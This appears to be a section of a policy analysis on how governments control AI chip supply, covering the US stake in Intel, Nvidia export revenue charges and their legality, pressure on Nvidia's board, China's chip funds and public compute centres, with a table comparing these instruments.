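In August 2025 the US government became the largest shareholder in Intel, which makes processors and is trying to win orders as a foundry. According to Intel, the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at $20.47 each. It used $8.9 billion of federal money that it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. Of this, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Pentagon.

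The government has no seat on Intel's board and no right to inside information, and with limited exceptions it must vote as the board recommends. Trump wrote that the United States "fully owns and controls 10% of INTEL", but his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the plan more accurately as "not governance" in Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks Intel Stake Without Governance Rights, Lutnick Says* (2025).

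The government arguably had more control over Intel when it was only giving the company grants. It could reclaim some of the $2.2 billion it had paid and take a share of profits, but the August deal cancelled both rights. A letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) complained that the money came with "no meaningful strings attached". None of the terms Intel announced restrict who may buy its chips, so BIS still has to do that through export licences.

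One term of the deal does protect American chipmaking. If Intel's share of its foundry business falls below 51 per cent, the government can buy another 5 per cent of Intel, or up to 240.5 million shares according to Intel's securities filing, at $20 a share. That right was worth roughly $1.2 billion just before the announcement, when Intel traded at $24.80, and would be worth about $9 billion at the late November 2026 price of $57.40. Other shareholders would bear that cost, so they have more reason to oppose a sale of the factories as the share price rises.

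TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) describes court papers in which a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel that refusing the stake "will have consequences" he could not predict. He also suggested the board consider the value of having a friend in the administration. The board described the terms as unattractive in its minutes but approved them within days.

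The papers come from a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner. He says the directors breached their duties by giving away $11 billion of stock for nothing meaningful. The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026) also reports his allegation that Intel's law firm had a conflict of interest, because the firm had promised the administration $100 million of free legal work. Intel replies that the board negotiated and won the immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department says the CHIPS Act allows the arrangement. The case moved to federal court in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

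How much the deal cost shareholders depends on what would have happened without it. If Intel would have received the grants anyway, it gave away shares worth $10.7 billion. If the administration would never have paid, Intel sold shares 17 per cent below the market price, which a company short of cash might reasonably accept.

Taxpayers have done well so far, though the stake's value has swung widely. It was worth about $61 billion at Intel's record close on 22 June 2026 and $24 billion on 6 November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). By the end of November it was worth close to $25 billion, still nearly three times what the government paid. About a third of the shares are in escrow until Intel makes progress on the Pentagon programme, according to Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*.

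The stake also helped Intel find partners. Reuters' *Nvidia invests $5 billion in Intel as rivals forge surprise AI alliance* (2025) says the stake gave the company a "too-strategic-to-fail aura" and attracted businesses that might want to please the president. This could help American manufacturing but still hurt innovation if customers choose a foundry for its political connections. It's hard to tell how much the stake contributed, because Intel was also benefiting from a general chip shortage.

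Intel treats the US government with some deference, even though the government is a passive shareholder. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called Lutnick before announcing a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, and that Lutnick approved. Intel later raised the sale to $20 billion, which would dilute the government's holding by about half a percentage point at that month's share price. A large private investor might have received the same call, but the government also decides Intel's export licences.

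### Taiwan's shares in TSMC

Taiwan's government owns about 6 per cent of TSMC through its National Development Fund, which has a representative on the company's board. The government once held about half of the company and sold most of its shares as TSMC grew.

The fund had its seat on TSMC's board while the company was making the dies that ended up in Huawei's processors. The seat was unlikely to prevent this, because directors approve budgets and new factories and don't check who is behind each of several hundred customers.

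Taiwan uses its laws to control what TSMC does. It reviews large foreign investments under the two-generation rule, and its trade authority restricted sales to Huawei and SMIC through an export list. Both powers would work equally well if the fund sold all its shares. The stake does bring in dividends and give officials an early view of the company's plans.

### Golden shares and nationalisation

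The American government received a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters, closing certain plants or shifting production abroad. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the administration objected.

China uses a similar method with internet companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with the right to appoint a director.

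A golden share in Nvidia could let officials veto a sale of the company or a contract with a particular customer. The veto over contracts would add little for foreign customers, since BIS can already refuse a licence. It would matter more for customers in the United States, whom export controls hardly affect.

In 2024 Britain fully nationalised a small chip factory in County Durham. The defence ministry paid about £20 million for the plant, which makes specialised chips for military equipment and was at risk of closing. Ownership made sense there because the state needed the chips and few others did.

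Nvidia, by contrast, passed $4 trillion in market value in July 2025 (Mukherjee, 2025, *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*). Buying it at that price would cost 17,000 times BIS's 2026 budget. Most of this would be an investment, since the government would own a very profitable company, but it would have to raise the money first. A president can't simply seize the company either. When Harry Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he needed authority from Congress.

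Nationalising TSMC would also endanger one of its main advantages, its customers' trust. They show it their designs because it doesn't compete with them, and some would be less willing to show those designs to a government.

### A share of the sales

Trump has also tried to raise money for the government from chip sales without the government owning the seller. In August 2025 he said he would license Nvidia's H20 for China if the company paid the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Days later the White House was still working out whether this was legal and how to collect the money, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House confirms its still figuring out the legality of revenue sharing*. In December he announced a 25 per cent charge for the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 he turned it into a tariff.

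The tariff applies when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan, on their way to the testing that BIS requires before they can go to China. Mayer Brown lists the chips it covers:

| Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

These narrow ranges exclude the H100, whose memory is too slow, and the B200, which is too fast. The tariff also exempts nearly every use in the United States, including large data centres, research and start-ups, so it falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported.

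If all 880,000 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 had been imported into the United States at $30,000 each, the tariff would have raised $6.6 billion, which is 28 times BIS's annual budget but little more than a thousandth of federal revenue. The actual amount must be far lower. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales in the three months to October would have raised at most $600 million, and less if some of the chips were H20s, which the tariff doesn't cover.

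Critics worry that a government that profits from sales will approve too many of them. The H20 case is weak evidence for this, because the administration had already agreed to license the chip in July 2025, a month before it asked for a 15 per cent share of the revenue. Mukherjee describes an intense lobbying campaign by Jensen Huang before that decision, and the administration officially linked the decision to a deal on rare earth magnets. Trump announced the H200 sales and the government's 25 per cent share together, so it is harder to tell whether the money influenced him. Even if it didn't, a later president who wanted to stop the sales would have to give up the revenue.

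During a shortage, the tariff could even reduce sales to China. Nvidia pays a $7,500 tariff to bring an H200 worth $30,000 through the United States. It would need about $37,500 from a Chinese buyer to earn as much as it would by shipping the chip directly from Taiwan to Germany for $30,000. But a tax is a poor way to protect national security, because the buyers most willing to pay it may include those working for the Chinese armed forces.

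### Is a charge on exports legal?

Three parts of American law could block this, and Dong (2026) explains them in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*. She works for a legal advocacy group and openly encourages lawsuits.

The Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging a fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. A 15 per cent share of licensed sales looks very much like one. The tariff is harder to challenge because customs collects it, not BIS. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the government may have used a tariff to avoid the ban on fees. Dong replies that the tariff is still the price of a licence, whoever collects it. But Mayer Brown points out that it also applies to chips passing through to other countries. Some buyers there need no licence, which supports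 the government's case.

The Constitution also gives Congress the power to tax. Trump relied on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. His stated concern was American dependence on foreign chips, yet the tariff exempts almost all the foreign chips Americans use. That mismatch is probably the weakest part of the government's case, but courts have read Section 232 broadly. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld President Gerald Ford's fees on imported oil under the same law.

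Finally, the constitution's Export Clause bans taxes on goods exported from any state. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports because the amount depended on the value of the cargo, not on the services the ship used. The 25 per cent tariff also depends on value. The H20 arrangement might escape the clause because those chips go directly from Taiwan to China, but H200s leave from the United States. Sending the H200s through the United States helps the government avoid the ban on licence fees, but it also makes the charge look more like a tax on exports.

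The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* also mentions the fee ban and the Export Clause as possible obstacles, but does not say that the charges are illegal.

Someone with a concrete injury would have to sue. The plaintiffs Dong suggests are Nvidia's competitors, American customers whose orders arrive late, and states that lose tax revenue. The states' losses could be tiny. If the tariff cost Nvidia $250 million and California taxed a tenth of its profits at 8.84 per cent, the state would lose about $2.2 million. That might be enough to bring a case, but it is hardly worth a fight with the federal government. Companies that need licences or Nvidia's chips have even less reason to sue.

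Shareholders have been more willing to go to court. Two sued in January 2026 for Nvidia's records on the payments, according to *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026). Paisner, who brought the Intel case, has also sued Nvidia's directors. Nvidia's lawyers say the company merely confirmed that it would follow federal regulations, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, which relays a WIRED report.

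### Pressure on Nvidia's board

In November 2026 Trump influenced who would run Nvidia, although the government has no known stake in the company. Huang had resigned over the affairs that brought the Megaspeed case to public attention. International Business Times UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors* gives the dates from company filings and statements. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November, and its chairman said on 17 November that the directors did not intend to bring him back. On 22 November they voted unanimously to reinstate him.

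In between, Trump and members of his administration lobbied the directors. Semafor's sources said Trump dialled into a board meeting, but he told CNBC only that he had been represented there. He also said "the board decided to do what we wanted to do", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers*. The board acknowledged "input from senior levels of the United States government".

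The directors had other reasons to change their minds. Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion of market value in the days after Huang left, and employees wanted him back. But the directors also knew that the administration controlled Nvidia's export licences. A government with that power doesn't need shares to influence a company. It may have more influence over Nvidia than its 9.9 per cent stake in Intel formally gives it over Intel.

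The episode also gave the government conflicting roles in an investigation. The attorney general said that the FBI was investigating and the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about the suspected spy. Eleven days later, Trump said his administration had assured the board that Huang posed no security problem.

Trump also has a personal interest. His financial disclosures show he bought $1 million to $5 million of Nvidia shares in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Trump Scrambles to Control Nvidia Leadership as Scandal Balloons*. Accounts in his name also bought Intel shares that year. The White House says his children manage his assets in a trust, and the coverage of the Intel purchases alleged no insider trading. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Lutnick's family affected his decisions.

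Congress responded by trying to take some decisions away from the president. Even Senate Republican leader John Thune promised strong export controls after Huang's return, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026).

### What state money bought in China

China is the largest test of state investment in chips. Its national fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or roughly $95 billion in total. TSMC's capital spending for 2025 and 2026 alone is about $100 billion. However, Chinese local governments and state banks have added a great deal to the Big Fund's money.

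Some of that money went to projects that failed. In 2017 a company called HSMC began building an advanced chip factory in Wuhan, with a planned investment of 128 billion yuan and a former TSMC executive to run it. The founders had almost no experience in chips. The company ran out of money in 2020 without producing a commercial chip, and the district government took over the site.

Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed group that bought chip companies with borrowed money, defaulted on its bonds the same year. A court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption in May 2025. Investigators also detained the head of the Big Fund and several of its managers in 2022.

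The same system also produced successes. Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory, began as part of Tsinghua Unigroup and sells products that compete with Samsung's. The city of Hefei backed CXMT, now the country's main hope for high-bandwidth memory. State-owned investors own a large minority stake in SMIC, so the company can accept lower profits than private owners might. SMIC's gross margin in 2024 was about 18 per cent, compared with 56 per cent at TSMC.

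State money can keep a chipmaker going through years of poor yields, which private investors are often unwilling to do. But it couldn't buy China the machines that foreign governments had blocked from export, and the country's largest foundries lost market share despite the subsidies.

Chinese data centres show another kind of waste. Local governments and companies announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, many in the hope of getting subsidies or cheap land. By early 2025 Chinese media were reporting that up to 80 per cent of the new computing capacity was idle. That figure is hard to verify, but if it is right, scarce chips were sitting unused while China's best developers complained of a shortage.

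China's funds provide little evidence about controlling access, because China built them to increase supply. When Beijing wanted companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, it used customs officials and warnings from regulators. The one exception was its rule that new data centres with state funding must use Chinese chips, which shows that public money can come with conditions on use.

### Public computing centres and jointly owned chips

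A government that owns the chips in a data centre can control access far more precisely than one that owns shares in their maker. The operator knows who has an account, can read the programs users submit and can stop a job immediately, so it avoids most of the difficulties of proving from outside what a chip is computing.

Most public centres are small and exist to give researchers more computing power. Isambard-AI, which opened fully in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, while the Colossus cluster of Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 that year. A California law of September 2025 set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, but the state has yet to fund it.

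In February 2025 the European Commission made a more ambitious proposal, a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At $30,000 each, the chips for one site would cost about $3 billion. Private companies would be partners in these sites, so governments would have to agree with them on who could use the chips.

Public centres can support safety work that companies have little reason to fund, and let officials test models without relying on a developer's hardware. But they control access only to their own chips, so a user whom Isambard-AI turned away could rent the same kind of chip from a private cloud company.

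The European Union also has a working example of joint ownership in EuroHPC, its supercomputer programme, which pays up to half the cost of a machine and receives a matching share of its time. The countries that pay the rest divide the remaining time according to their contributions. But the machines use American chips, so American law would still apply if the owners moved those chips to another country.

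Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, suggested a larger version in 2025. They modelled it on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States held 61 per cent of Intelsat at the start, and its share fell as other countries used the network more. An AI project like this could reassure allies who now fear losing access to chips whenever the US government changes a rule. It would do less to reassure China if the United States and its allies held most of the votes.

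The nuclear industry shows both the appeal of joint ownership and one of its weaknesses. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together through a company called Urenco, so that none of them would have a secret programme of its own. A few years later Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch contractor, copied Urenco's centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan. Someone working at a shared AI centre could likewise copy a model's weights, even if the chips never left the building.

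Governments could also supervise computing together without owning any of it. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would put all but the smallest clusters in declared sites under international monitoring, though the chips could stay in private hands. This looks more practical for an agreement between rivals, because neither would have to give the other a share of its hardware.

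### The instruments compared

The ratings below are rough judgements based on the cases in this and earlier sections. "Checks" means verifying the location and use of chips.

| Criterion | Export controls | Checks | Minority stake or golden share | Nationalised chipmaker | Public or joint centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach over foreign users | High while they need American technology | Medium | Very low | Low after the first sale | Only its own users |
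| Control of domestic use | Very low | Low so far | Low | High over who can buy | High inside the centre |
| Information | Buyers and stated uses | Good on place, poor on use | Little, in Intel's case | The company's records | Users and their programs |
| Speed | Days to months | Months for location, years for use | Weeks | Slow, needs a law | Years |
| Public cost | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Millions a year | Billions, partly recoverable | Trillions for Nvidia | Billions for a large site |
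| Effect on innovation | Lost sales, small in a shortage | Small if secure | Favours one company | Less competition | Helps researchers short of chips |
| Conflict of interest | Low, unless the state takes a cut | Low to medium | High if the regulator holds the shares | High | Medium |
| Concentration of power | Medium | Low, but high if chips need a licence to run | Medium | Very high | Medium, less if joint |
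| Reversibility | Easy | Easy | Fairly easy | Hard | Fairly easy |

Suppose the US government owned all of Nvidia and sold 1,000 H100s to a distributor in Malaysia under a contract that banned resale. If the distributor resold them to a company in Shenzhen, the government could sue the distributor and refuse to sell it more. But the contract would not bind the Shenzhen company, the freight company or any later reseller. Export law can apply to all of them, and prosecutors can use it to bring criminal charges. Owning Nvidia would also give the government no control over AMD's chips or Chinese-designed chips made at TSMC.

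State ownership has a clearer advantage in directing production. As owner, the state could tell Nvidia to serve universities before advertising companies, or to stop designing chips that fall just within the export limits. Nvidia redesigned its products for China three times for the revenue. But a state-owned Nvidia would have the same incentive if the finance ministry relied on its profits. For factories in the United States, the government can already put urgent orders first under the Defense Production Act, without buying shares.

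Regulated companies lobby, and Huang has done so very successfully, but state ownership wouldn't end lobbying. Intel's chief executive can speak directly to the commerce secretary, and managers of a fully state-owned company would argue for its interests from inside the government. The public might hear less of the argument, because a private company's rivals oppose its campaign.

The American arrangement needlessly worsens conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and, through BIS, decides which chips Intel and its competitors may export. Each dollar added to Intel's share price raises the value of the department's stake by $433 million. China provided 29 per cent of Intel's revenue in 2024, so a strict export rule on ordinary processors would reduce the value of the government's investment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises governments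 to separate ownership from regulation. Moving the shares to an independent fund would be a simple improvement.

The government's other investments are hard to supervise too. Asianet Newsable, citing a Fortune report, reports that four agencies hold 32 equity positions, with no combined record of them. Only one of those agencies has clear legal authority to own shares. The holdings also have no dedicated inspector general, unlike the bank rescues after the 2008 financial crisis.

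Critics of the Intel deal disagree about what was wrong with it. The senator who wrote to Lutnick wanted conditions to protect workers and taxpayers. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute called it "straight-up coercion" and fears that companies will follow politics instead of their business judgement, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) argues that the government is picking winners and disadvantaging other, possibly better, companies. Stricter conditions would address the senator's objection but strengthen Lincicome's.

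The strongest objection to full nationalisation is the power it would give to whoever runs the government. Under export controls, even American developers whom the president dislikes can buy chips. If the state owned the supply, officials could reward friendly companies and cut off critics, and a small group might control the most capable AI systems. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in a 2025 report that such a group could use AI to seize power, because it would no longer need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. Courts and legislatures could still restrain a state-owned company, but a president can do a lot before they act, as the pressure on Intel and Nvidia shows.

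State ownership also takes longer to undo than a rule. Britain rescued the bank now called NatWest in 2008 and sold its last shares in May 2025, recovering in total about £10 billion less than it had paid. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule with a single announcement. Chips already exported are much harder to get back, whoever owned the company that sold them.
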